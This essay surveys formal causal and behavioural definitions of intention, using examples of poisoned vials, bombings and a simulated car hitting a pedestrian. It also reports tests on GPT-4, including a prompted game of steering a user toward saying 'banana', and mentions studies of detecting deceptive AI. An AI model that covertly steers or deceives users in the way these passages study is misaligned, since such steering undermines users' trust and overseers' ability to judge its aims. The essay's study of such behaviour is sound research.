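One way to separate intended outcomes from side effects is to suppose that an outcome is guaranteed and ask whether the agent still has a reason to choose as it did. If the attendant holding the vial labelled "medicine" learned that the patient would recover anyway, the attendant would no longer have a reason to give it. Learning that the patient would have a bitter taste in the mouth anyway would make no difference. Computer scientists have built several formal definitions of intention on this idea. These definitions give sensible answers for many agents with false beliefs, but they fail for agents that choose badly given their beliefs.

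### A causal model of the vial

A structural causal model represents a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and an equation sets each of the other variables from those that influence it. For the vial, let C be 1 if it holds medicine and 0 if it holds poison, let R be 1 if the patient would recover untreated, and let A be 1 if the attendant gives the vial. C and R are exogenous. The equation for survival, S, is:

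S = C if A = 1, and S = R if A = 0

A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables. Given the context and the action, the equation determines whether the patient lives. We model an intervention by replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value. For example, setting S = 1 makes the patient survive whatever the attendant does, without changing the contents of the vial.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent by its epistemic state, which consists of a probability distribution over causal settings (a model together with a context) and a utility function over complete outcomes. The probabilities are those the agent held before acting. An attendant who has read "medicine", and who thinks the patient's natural chances have nothing to do with the vial, considers four contexts possible:

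| Vial holds | Untreated, the patient would | Probability | If given | If withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | recover | 0.36 | survives | survives |
| medicine | die | 0.54 | survives | dies |
| poison | recover | 0.04 | dies | survives |
| poison | die | 0.06 | dies | dies |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, giving the vial has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.4, as before.

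### What the agent meant to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an action as intended if the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. Giving the vial meets this definition. The need for an alternative excludes cases such as an epileptic seizure. It also excludes Davidson's example of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and is so upset by the thought that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he had no alternative at that moment. Whether someone who obeys a gunman intended to do so depends on whether the model includes refusing and being killed as an option.

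Intended outcomes take more work. To find out which variables the agent intended to affect by doing *a*, the assessor proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a reference set, REF(*a*), of alternative actions.
2. Choose a set of variables, O′, and fix each at the value it would have in each context if the agent did *a*.
3. Work out the expected utility of each alternative with those variables fixed.
4. Check whether the best alternative is now at least as good as *a*. If so, the variables in O′ are enough to explain why the agent preferred *a*.
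5. Check that O′ is minimal, meaning that no smaller set passes step 4.

The condition in step 4 is:

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with O′ fixed as under *a*), for *a′* in REF(*a*)

An agent intends to affect the variables in a minimal set that, when fixed at the values they would take under the chosen action, makes some alternative action at least as good. For example, the attendant's expected utility is 0.9 for giving the vial and 0.4 for withholding it. If we fix the patient's survival as it would be after giving the vial, withholding it also gets 0.9. The attendant therefore intended to affect whether the patient survived, since fixing that variable makes withholding as good as giving, and fixing nothing does not.

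This does not yet settle whether the attendant wanted survival or death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who believes that removing part of a cancerous lung is the only way to save a patient, although the operation is dangerous. The doctor operates and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but a murderer intends that too. They therefore add that an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of a variable only if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value possible given the action, and expects no other possible value to be better. The operation could have led to cure or death, and cure was better, so the doctor intended a cure.

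Minimality matters most when an agent has several reasons. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Sibella will have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis expects to escape punishment, and he values Rufus's death at 100 and Sibella's at 0. If Rufus's death is held fixed whatever Louis does, leaving the bomb at home is also worth 100, so Rufus's death alone explains the choice. Fixing both deaths would explain it too, but that set is not minimal, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

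Suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb because it would kill Sibella. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it because it would kill Rufus. A simple test applied to one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. Under the full definition, fixing one death raises the value of leaving the bomb at home only to 50, and fixing both raises it to 100. The minimal set contains both deaths, so Louis intended both.

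### The assessor's choices

Which outcomes count as intended depends on which variables the model contains. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five other people. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that the single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The choice of variables matters in the same way as the choice of description for Oedipus, who intended to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother. The assessor should therefore use the distinctions that the agent itself makes.

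The reference set, meaning the alternatives an action is compared with, matters as much. Suppose a man can take one of two jobs that each pay $1,000, or stay unemployed. The first job would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working costs him 1. He takes the first job, which has a utility of 7, against 6 for the second and 0 for unemployment. Compared with unemployment, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because getting only one of these without working would still be worse than taking the job. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money either way.

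"Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take *that* job?" are different questions, so they can reasonably have different answers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the action with a default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes with what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about the right model.

### Hoping and intending

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that their definition departs from ordinary speech when success is unlikely. It sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient with an operation that has a 30% chance of complete remission. People more often say that the agent *hopes* for the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that it may make sense in such cases to consider all reasonably good outcomes, not just the best. The ticket buyer might be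 happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor might be happy with ten years of remission.

The concession is about a verb, and the definition itself still requires only that the agent give the outcome a probability above zero. Ashton (2021) defends the same position on legal grounds in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. An assassin who kills the target from so far away that a hit was very unlikely still intended the killing, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. The doctor, the assassin and the poisoner whose dose had a 5% chance of killing all acted because of a small chance of success, so it is better to count their outcomes as intended and report the odds separately.

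### Fixing an outcome only where the agent makes a difference

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the earlier definition so that it picks out particular outcomes in particular contexts. They apply it to policies as well as single actions. Their definition works in these steps:

1. Take the agent's policy π and an alternative policy π̂ from the reference set.
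2. Fix an outcome so that it occurs under π̂ as it would under π.
3. Ask whether π̂ has become at least as good as π. If it has, the outcome explains why the agent chose π instead of π̂.
4. If one outcome is not enough, fix several. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, when no one of these would have been enough.
5. Require that no smaller set of outcomes, fixed in no smaller set of contexts, would do.

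In symbols, with Y for the outcomes and W for the contexts in which they are fixed:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as under π in the contexts W)

In the vial problem, withholding the vial starts at 0.4 and needs to reach 0.9. Guaranteeing survival in the context where the vial holds medicine and the patient would otherwise die adds 0.54, for a total of 0.94, so survival need not be guaranteed in any other context. The attendant therefore intentionally causes survival in that context only. In the context where the vial holds medicine and the patient would have recovered anyway, the attendant's choice makes no difference to survival.

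This example shows why Ward and colleagues can prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some context only if, in the agent's own model, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in that context. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, perhaps with some other facts held as they were. If the alternative policy produced the same outcome in that context, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so minimality would remove the context from the set. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause what it believes it cannot influence. The causation only has to hold in the agent's model, so the poisoner who used sugar by mistake still intends the death.

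Ward and colleagues make two objections to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of "bringing about" in terms of the best possible value. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that gains utility when a user keeps watching. It gains the most utility when the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the algorithm cannot influence. Under the definition, the algorithm nevertheless intends the user to "watch" while asleep. It also does not intend the user to watch while awake, because that outcome is only second best, even though the algorithm chose the content for that reason. Counting all reasonably good outcomes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested for agents that hope, would meet the second objection but not the first. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids both problems.

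*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies their definition to the design of algorithms, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. The assessor then needs the designers' causal model rather than the algorithm's, because the reasons for the architecture are the designers' reasons. The designers may know things about the world that the algorithm cannot detect.

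### Louis and his uncle

A story from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm has long been a test for theories of intention. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes Louis so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

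Ward and colleagues explain this with two causal models. In the objective model, one variable represents both the pedestrian's death and the uncle's. Louis's subjective model has a separate variable for each death, and nothing he does while driving causes his uncle's death on the road. Their theorem therefore implies that he did not intentionally cause his uncle's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Louis thought the pedestrian was extremely unlikely to be his uncle, so he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, and doing so was not an intended action.

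Both explanations depend on Louis's failure to recognise his uncle, but he also lost control of the car. If he had recognised his uncle a moment before his hands began to shake, hitting the pedestrian would have been the available result he most preferred. Both definitions would then imply that he intended the death, provided the model lists steering away as an alternative. To avoid this, the assessor has to say that a man whose hands are shaking has no alternatives, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say of the climber. That is probably right, but the assessor must add it to the model, because the definitions account only for what Louis believed and not for whether he was steering.

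### Adding foreseen side effects

None of these definitions covers oblique intent. Ashton extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to include it. Suppose that an agent directly intends some outcome by doing *a*. The agent also obliquely intends a side effect, at a confidence level C between 0 and 1, if at least one of these conditions holds:

(a) P(side effect | *a*) > C

(b) P(side effect | *a*, intended outcome occurs) > C

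The probabilities are the agent's own estimates. Condition (b) covers an aircraft owner whose bomb is unreliable but will kill everyone on board if it works. Neither condition involves utility, so an assessor who has established one intended outcome needs only the agent's beliefs to identify the obliquely intended ones. Ashton notes that the definition is broad, since a bomber who would otherwise have gone shopping has an oblique intention not to go shopping.

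Ashton also requires the side effect to concern a different variable from the intended outcome. The desperate attendant with the last vial has a credence of 0.95 that the patient will die, which satisfies condition (a) at a confidence level of 0.9. But the attendant directly intends the patient's survival, and death and survival are values of the same variable, so under this requirement the attendant does not obliquely intend the death.

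The protection does not always cover an agent who causes harm to prevent something worse. In an example that Ashton takes from the lawyer J. C. Smith, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grave injury and that the fire would kill the child. If injury and survival are separate variables, the father obliquely intends the injury. Ashton thinks that a surgeon who has to hurt a patient to save them needs an excuse from outside the theory of intention, such as the defence of necessity, and the father seems to need one too.

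### The attendant who treated eight patients

So far, every agent has made the best choice given its own beliefs and preferences. Suppose instead that ten patients are waiting, and a cupboard holds a vial labelled "medicine" for each. The attendant takes eight vials on a trolley, treats eight patients and leaves two untreated. Each survivor is worth 1, and the attendant believes that a patient survives with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.4 if not. The expected number of survivors is therefore 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 8. A second trip to the cupboard would have raised it to 9 with no penalty.

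| Option | Expected utility, nothing fixed | Expected utility, survivors fixed as if eight were treated |
|---|---|---|
| Treat eight | 8 | 8 |
| Treat none | 4 | 8 |
| Treat all ten | 9 | 8 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition works well if the reference set contains only "treat none". Treating nobody is worse than treating eight (4 versus 8) when nothing is fixed, but just as good once the survivors are fixed. By this definition, the attendant therefore intended to affect who survived.

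The result changes if the reference set also contains "treat all ten". That option is worth 9 with no variables fixed, so the empty set already meets the condition 8 ≤ 9 and is the only minimal set. On this definition, the attendant who took eight vials to eight patients did not intend to affect anything by doing so. Giving the vials was not an intended action either, because a better one was available.

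This cannot be right, because the attendant gave each vial to save a patient, and failing to save two more does not cancel that purpose. Under the definition, the size of the mistake doesn't matter. The attendant would count as intending the patients' survival if treating all ten were worth 7.99, but not if it were worth 8, so even a tie is enough to rule out intention. An attendant who has two identical vials and gives a patient the one on the left has made no mistake, but counts as intending nothing if the one on the right is in the reference set.

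An assessor who uses the objective model will produce many more of these failures. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, restate Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition from a third party's point of view and assume that all the agents know the structure of the situation. In the objective model, the attendant who missed the notice about swapped labels chose the worse option, and so intended nothing under this definition. Hammond and colleagues recognise that relaxing their assumption should allow more subjective definitions. If the assessor uses the attendant's own credences, giving the vial is the better option, and the attendant counts as intending to cure.

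The attendant with the trolley needs a different remedy, because the second trip is better even by the attendant's own credences.

### Options overlooked and options misjudged

If the second trip never occurred to the attendant, it has no place in a model of how the attendant saw the situation, and the assessor can leave it out of both the reference set and the list of available actions. "Treat none" is then the only alternative, and the definition gives the right answer. This repair is principled because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already let the list of actions depend on how the assessor models the agent's choice, but it requires the assessor to find out which options the agent had in mind.

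Or perhaps the attendant considered the second trip but rushed the sum and got 7 instead of 9. The subjective model can't include this error as another false belief. The probabilities in an epistemic state cover what the vials hold and how the patients would do without them, and the attendant has these right. The expected number of survivors follows from them by arithmetic, so in the model, anyone with this epistemic state gets the sum right.

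The assessor can still drop "treat all ten" from the reference set and compare the action only with treating nobody. This restores the intention to affect survival but not the intended action, because the definition of an intended action compares it with everything the agent could have done. Dropping the option also discards a comparison the agent made. Suppose the man with two job offers now values pleasing his parents at 4. The job that would please them has a utility of 8, and the job that would impress his girlfriend has a utility of 7, but he adds up wrongly and takes the second. If we remove the better job from the reference set, we can still derive that he wanted the money and wanted to impress his girlfriend, but not that he chose this job over the other because he wanted to impress her.

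The definition could instead use the totals the agent actually calculated. The attendant's 7 is less than 8, so the empty set no longer passes. But the definition also needs a total for treating all ten with the survivors fixed, which the attendant never calculated. The assessor would have to predict what total the attendant would have reached, and that requires a model of how the agent makes mistakes when planning.

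Changing the minimality condition doesn't help. Ashton's restatement considers only smaller sets that contain the variable under test, which excludes the empty set. The definition then attributes far too many intentions to the mistaken attendant. For example, the attendant doesn't care how many vials are left in the cupboard. But with that number fixed at two, treating all ten patients is still worth 9, which is more than 8, and no smaller set contains the variable. The definition therefore implies that the attendant intended to leave two vials in the cupboard.

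Ward and colleagues' wording avoids part of the problem. Their definition requires *an* alternative policy that becomes as good once the outcomes are fixed, and minimality is most naturally read as applying to that same alternative. Their appendix supports this reading, because it restates the earlier definition with intention defined relative to a single alternative. We can therefore compare treating eight patients with treating none, ignore the better option, and conclude that the attendant intended the patients to survive. We can also handle the two identical vials by comparing giving one of them with giving neither.

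The escape works only if the reference set contains something worse than what the agent did. Suppose the hospital forbids leaving everyone untreated, so the only alternative to treating eight patients is treating ten. Then 8 ≤ 9 holds with nothing fixed, and the attendant again intends nothing under the definition. We could add a worse option, such as smashing the vials, but adding worse options is risky. If the reference set includes strangling the patient, an attendant who brings the patient a cup of tea counts as intending to keep the patient alive by bringing it. The definition therefore still depends on someone choosing sensible alternatives, and it has no rule for choosing them when the agent has erred.

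These failures carry over to oblique intent, because Ashton's definition starts from an outcome that the agent directly intends. Suppose the owner of the aircraft considered selling it, and by the owner's own figures a sale would have brought in more than the insurance, but the owner made an arithmetic mistake and planted the bomb. On this definition, if selling is in the reference set, the owner intended nothing by planting the bomb, and so did not obliquely intend the deaths. Ashton acknowledges that assuming agents maximise utility is a strong requirement, because their rationality may be limited.

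### Testing for intention by changing the world

All these definitions depend on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to observe. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version that doesn't require the assessor to know what the agent wants. They treat an agent as a policy oracle, a function that gives the agent's policy for every intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing the outcome, as part of a minimal set, changes its policy.

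Their equivalence theorem connects this to the subjective definition. It makes two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. It must also choose a policy over an alternative only when that policy is strictly better. Under these assumptions, an agent behaviourally intends an outcome if and only if it subjectively intends it:

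- Suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when we fix an outcome, but did not subjectively intend it. Then π is still strictly better than π̂ after the fix, so switching was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose the agent subjectively intended the outcome. Then π̂ is at least as good as π after the fix. If it is strictly better, an optimal agent must abandon π. If the two are equal, the agent abandons π because it no longer has an advantage.

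Robust optimality rules out the attendant with the trolley, along with almost all false beliefs about how the world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, one can reconstruct the true causal model from the policies of an agent that stays optimal under a large enough range of changes. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate, and its possible error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof covers decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further. A robustly optimal agent may not know what a particular vial holds, but it cannot be wrong about how reliable the labels are. The theorem therefore guarantees that the behavioural test works for agents that lack information,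 but not for agents that are misinformed or reason badly.

The agent also has to know about the intervention. Suppose a colleague has secretly given the patient a drug that guarantees recovery, whatever is in the vial. The attendant, unaware of this, gives the vial as usual, but would have put it away on hearing about the drug. An assessor who saw only that fixing the outcome did not change the attendant's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the attendant did not intend recovery.

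In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse on slippery ice moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time, and cheese is to its right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should start going left, but only once it has learned about the change, for instance over repeated trials. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish interventions made before an agent selects its policy, which it can take into account, from those made afterwards, which leave its policy unchanged.

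The assessor therefore has to fix the outcome both in the world and in the agent's picture of it. The easiest way to do this with a person is to tell them that the outcome is fixed. But the attendant has to believe this, and may infer other things from it, such as that the doctors no longer trust the vials. If the attendant then puts the vial away, it may be out of fear of poison rather than because recovery is already certain.

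### Early trials on artificial agents

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on two kinds of system. One was agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In experiments published in 2022, researchers moved the coin and found that agents trained on the standard version still ran to the end. Even a coin placed directly in front of an agent did not change its course, so Ward and colleagues concluded that it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places collected them, and no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was in front of them, so by the same test they intended to get the coin.

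The conclusion about the standard agents is plausible but not certain. Ward and colleagues could not check every set of outcomes, and they note that the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy is usually frozen, so it cannot adapt to a change in how its actions affect the world, although the training process that produced it would have adapted. A visible coin signals that something has changed, but an agent that has only ever found coins at the far end may be unable to use that signal. The agent might therefore ignore the coin because it does not understand the new situation, or because it has no interest in coins.

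The other system was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user told it that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 urged him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that it had intended him to get help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and it kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

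A third trial gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would know how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised this from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful once the explosive was mentioned explicitly. The added sentence was supposed to fix the outcome that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also gave GPT-4 new information, and the test does not show which of the two changed the reply.

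This difficulty is worse for language models than for people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A sentence about an ambulance may therefore change the scene the model is acting out, as well as what it expects to happen in it.

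In the banana game, the model's goal came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a model deceives after someone has given it an objective, that objective may be entirely external, so the behaviour cannot show that the model has an aim of its own. This is a good reason for caution about what the model would do under other instructions, but a weaker reason to deny that it acted to bring about the outcome. A hired assassin also gets the target from someone else, but still acts to bring about the death.

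## Measuring intention from choices when part of the world is hidden

An investigator who arrives after an accident often has a record of what happened and a copy of the program that was in control. Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed a method for this situation. It measures how close the agent came to doing everything it could to bring the outcome about, whereas the intervention test checks whether the agent would change its behaviour if the outcome were already fixed. Their method gives sensible results when the agent's beliefs are roughly accurate, but a single false belief can reverse them.

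### The intention quotient and the scope of agency

The assessor models the situation as a Markov decision process and represents the outcome as a set of states, such as all the states in which a car has hit a pedestrian. The assessor also chooses a reference set of policies for comparison, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the outcome under any policy in the reference set, Pmax and Pmin.
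2. Find the probability of reaching it under the agent's own policy, Pagent.
3. Calculate the scope of agency, which is the difference the agent's choices could have made: σ = Pmax − Pmin.
4. Calculate the intention quotient, which places the agent between the two extremes: ρ = (Pagent − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin).

If the probability of a collision could have been anything from 0.2 to 0.7, and the agent's policy made it 0.6, the scope is 0.5 and the quotient is 0.8. An agent that knew everything and planned perfectly would have a quotient of 1 for an outcome it was aiming at. Real agents fall short of this, so in their experiments Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour, provided the scope is at least 0.5. The scope condition rules out cases like that of a driver whose brakes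 have failed, who could get a quotient of 1 for raising the chance of a crash from 0.98 to 0.99.

An accident usually unfolds over many moments. The scope for the whole sequence is the average of the scopes at those moments. The overall quotient is an average weighted by scope, so moments when the agent had more influence count more. For example, if an agent has a quotient of 1 at a moment when its scope is 0.6, and a quotient of 0 at a moment when its scope is 0.1, its overall quotient is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

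When the figures support neither verdict, the assessor adds counterfactual scenarios, which are sequences of events that end in the same outcome but differ in some details. An expert can propose them, for example by asking what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. A program can also generate them by varying chosen features within set limits. The assessor pools the results and keeps adding scenarios until the figures pass the thresholds or the number of scenarios reaches a limit.

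### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated street with a crosswalk. A parked truck hid part of the street from an approaching car, and the road was slippery, so braking and accelerating often had little effect. The car hit a pedestrian who was crossing. The reference set left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing a driver with a car that barely moves would be unfair.

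In the original scenario the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18. The car had behaved almost as if a collision were its goal, but it could do little to cause or prevent one, so there was no verdict. The researchers then varied the length and slipperiness of the wet stretch, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there, adding five scenarios at a time. The figures below for the larger sets are averages over five runs.

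| Scenarios, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The scope reached the threshold with 21 scenarios, and the verdict was that the car had shown evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian. Stopping as soon as the figures pass the thresholds could favour a verdict in borderline cases, since each new batch is another chance to reach one. This is not a serious problem here because the quotient was already above 0.75 after six scenarios and only the scope was too low.

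The researchers also compared three drivers, which Cano Córdoba (2025) describes in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method. The first, the driver from the original analysis, was designed to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The second ignored the pedestrian completely, and the third was cautious. In this comparison, the first driver ended with a quotient of 0.86 after 21 scenarios, and the third with 0.14 after 26. The second stayed at about 0.53 and still had no verdict after 100.

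The results therefore match the designs, but three drivers written for a demonstration are a weak test. Cano Córdoba says a more thorough validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements of what the drivers intended, and leaves that experiment to others.

### What the thesis changes

The thesis gives three reasons an agent might fall short of the best policy for its goal. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a model of the environment that differs slightly from the real one. Cano Córdoba allows for all three by expecting an intentional agent's policy only to be close to the best one. He calls the thresholds from the car study "reasonable arbitrary choices". He suggests that in practice everyone involved should agree on the thresholds beforehand and match them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal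 trial than in most civil cases.

Under a new definition of commitment over time, an agent is committed to an outcome if, from some moment on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still achievable but not yet practically certain. An agent can therefore give up on a hopeless goal, or move on from one it has secured, and still count as committed. But what is achievable depends on Pmax and Pmin, which come from the assessor's model. A gunman who stops shooting because he wrongly thinks his victim is dead would therefore not count as committed, although he was committed for as long as he thought there was anything left to do.

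Cano Córdoba also proves that the quotient for avoiding an outcome is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, with the same scope. The cautious driver's quotient is 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian, so it is 0.86 for avoiding a collision. He suggests that recklessness and negligence will show up as quotients near the middle, like that of the driver that ignored the pedestrian.

### The vial on the true state and on the belief state

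The attendant with the mislabelled vial is a harder test. The vial really holds poison, so the patient's chance of death is 1 if the attendant gives it and 0.6 if not. The quotient for death is therefore (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 1, the highest possible, even though the attendant was trying to save the patient. The scope is 0.4, so there would be no verdict yet under the thresholds from the car study.

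Restricting the reference set to policies that the attendant could follow does not change the quotient. A policy in a Markov decision process can depend on any part of the state, so the unrestricted set may include policies that depend on what is in the vial, which the attendant could not see. The attendant could follow only four policies, which depend on the label alone. When the label reads "medicine", the attendant gives the poison under "follow the label" and "always give", and the chance of death is 1. Under "never give" and "defy the label", the attendant withholds it, and the chance is 0.6. Pmax and Pmin are therefore the same as before. The restriction changes which policies we compare, but we still calculate their results in a state that the attendant thought unlikely.

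The remedy is to average over the attendant's belief state. At the attendant's credence of 0.1 in poison, giving the vial carries only a 0.1 chance of death:

ρ = (0.1 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0

The scope is now 0.5, which just meets the threshold, so the verdict is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The same calculation also identifies the would-be killer who thinks the labels are swapped. For this attendant, the chance of death is 0.9 if they give the vial and 0.6 if they withhold it, so the quotient is 1. The scope is only 0.3, so an assessor would want more scenarios before reaching a verdict.

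Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses this kind of averaging to define an agent's degree of blame, which is its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

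Counterfactual scenarios can partly serve the same purpose, but only if they vary what the attendant could not see. Suppose an assessor keeps the poison and the false label and changes only the patient's health, so that the chance of death without treatment is 0.2. The quotient is again 1 and the scope is 0.8. Pooling this scenario with the original gives a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.6, so the extra scenario only makes the mistaken verdict that the attendant intentionally killed the patient look more certain.

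If the assessor varies the contents and the label instead, an attendant who follows the label produces these results:

| Vial holds | Label | Frequency | Attendant | Quotient for death | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | "medicine" | 0.05 | gives | 1 | 0.4 |
| poison | "poison" | 0.45 | withholds | 0 | 0.4 |
| medicine | "medicine" | 0.45 | gives | 0 | 0.6 |
| medicine | "poison" | 0.05 | withholds | 1 | 0.6 |

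Weighting all four scenarios equally gives a quotient of 0.5 and no verdict. Weighting them by how often they occur gives a quotient of 0.1 and a scope of 0.5, which clears the attendant. In the car study, the researchers drew each feature's values uniformly from a range, which is closer to equal weighting. To choose the right weights, an assessor has to know what was hidden from the agent and how likely each possibility was.

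### A side effect of speeding

A verdict about an agent's intention can be wrong even when the agent has no false beliefs. For example, suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon along a road with speed cameras. At 30 km/h, the parcel has a 0.1 chance of arriving on time and no camera will flash. At 50 km/h, the chances of arriving on time and of a camera flashing are both 0.5. At 70 km/h, they are 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. The courier knows these probabilities and drives at 70 km/h.

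Delivering on time and setting off a camera both have a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.8, so the method gives the same result for both. But the courier does not want to be photographed, and would have driven just as fast if the cameras had been switched off. Even a courier who compromised by driving at 50 km/h, giving up much of the chance of arriving on time, would have a quotient of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, for setting off a camera. The method measures how well a policy serves an outcome, and a policy can serve an outcome well even if the agent does not care about it.

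A scenario with no deadline would separate the two outcomes. The courier would then drive at 30 km/h, and the quotient for the camera would fall to 0. But the method pools its scenarios and gives no extra weight to the one that reveals the courier's aim. If four of five scenarios keep the deadline and the scope is the same in each, the pooled quotient is 0.8 and the verdict is still "intentional".

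Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, avoid this by asking specific questions and keeping the answers separate. In their example, a self-driving car believes that another car is signalling a right turn, so it enters an intersection without having the right of way. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The investigator starts from the car's logs, which record the world as the car perceived it. Software translates the driving program into logic and proves what the program would have decided in other situations. Two questions are enough to distinguish three kinds of car:

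| Kind of car | Could a different turn signal have kept it waiting? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological, looking for chances to crash | no | yes |

The pathological car waits in the second situation to lure the other car into its path. Averaging its answers with those from ordinary junctions would hide this. Because the investigator starts from the logs, they also don't blame the car for a misread signal. But the logs contain only the program's inputs, not the probability it assigned to a crash, and the investigator has to think of the right questions.

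### Whether looser thresholds can replace beliefs

Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that studying policies this way leaves the agent's beliefs unknown, so they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention. Their thresholds allow the agent's choices to differ somewhat from those of a perfectly informed agent, which works when the agent's beliefs are slightly wrong. Suppose the true chance that a vial holds medicine is 0.39, and an attendant who wants to cure the patient puts it at 0.41. The break-even point is 0.4, so the attendant wrongly gives the vial. The quotient for death is 1, but the scope is only 0.01, which is too small for a verdict. In this problem, an attendant trying to cure the patient can get a high quotient for death only if the attendant's credence is off by more than the scope. Requiring a scope of 0.5 therefore protects any such attendant whose credence is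 within 0.5 of the true chance.

Raising the upper threshold does not fix larger errors. The false label moved the quotient for death from 0 to 1, so any threshold high enough to clear the attendant would also clear every murderer. The measure can also miss a real intention to kill. If a would-be poisoner gives a patient medicine from a vial labelled "poison", the quotient for death on the true state is 0.

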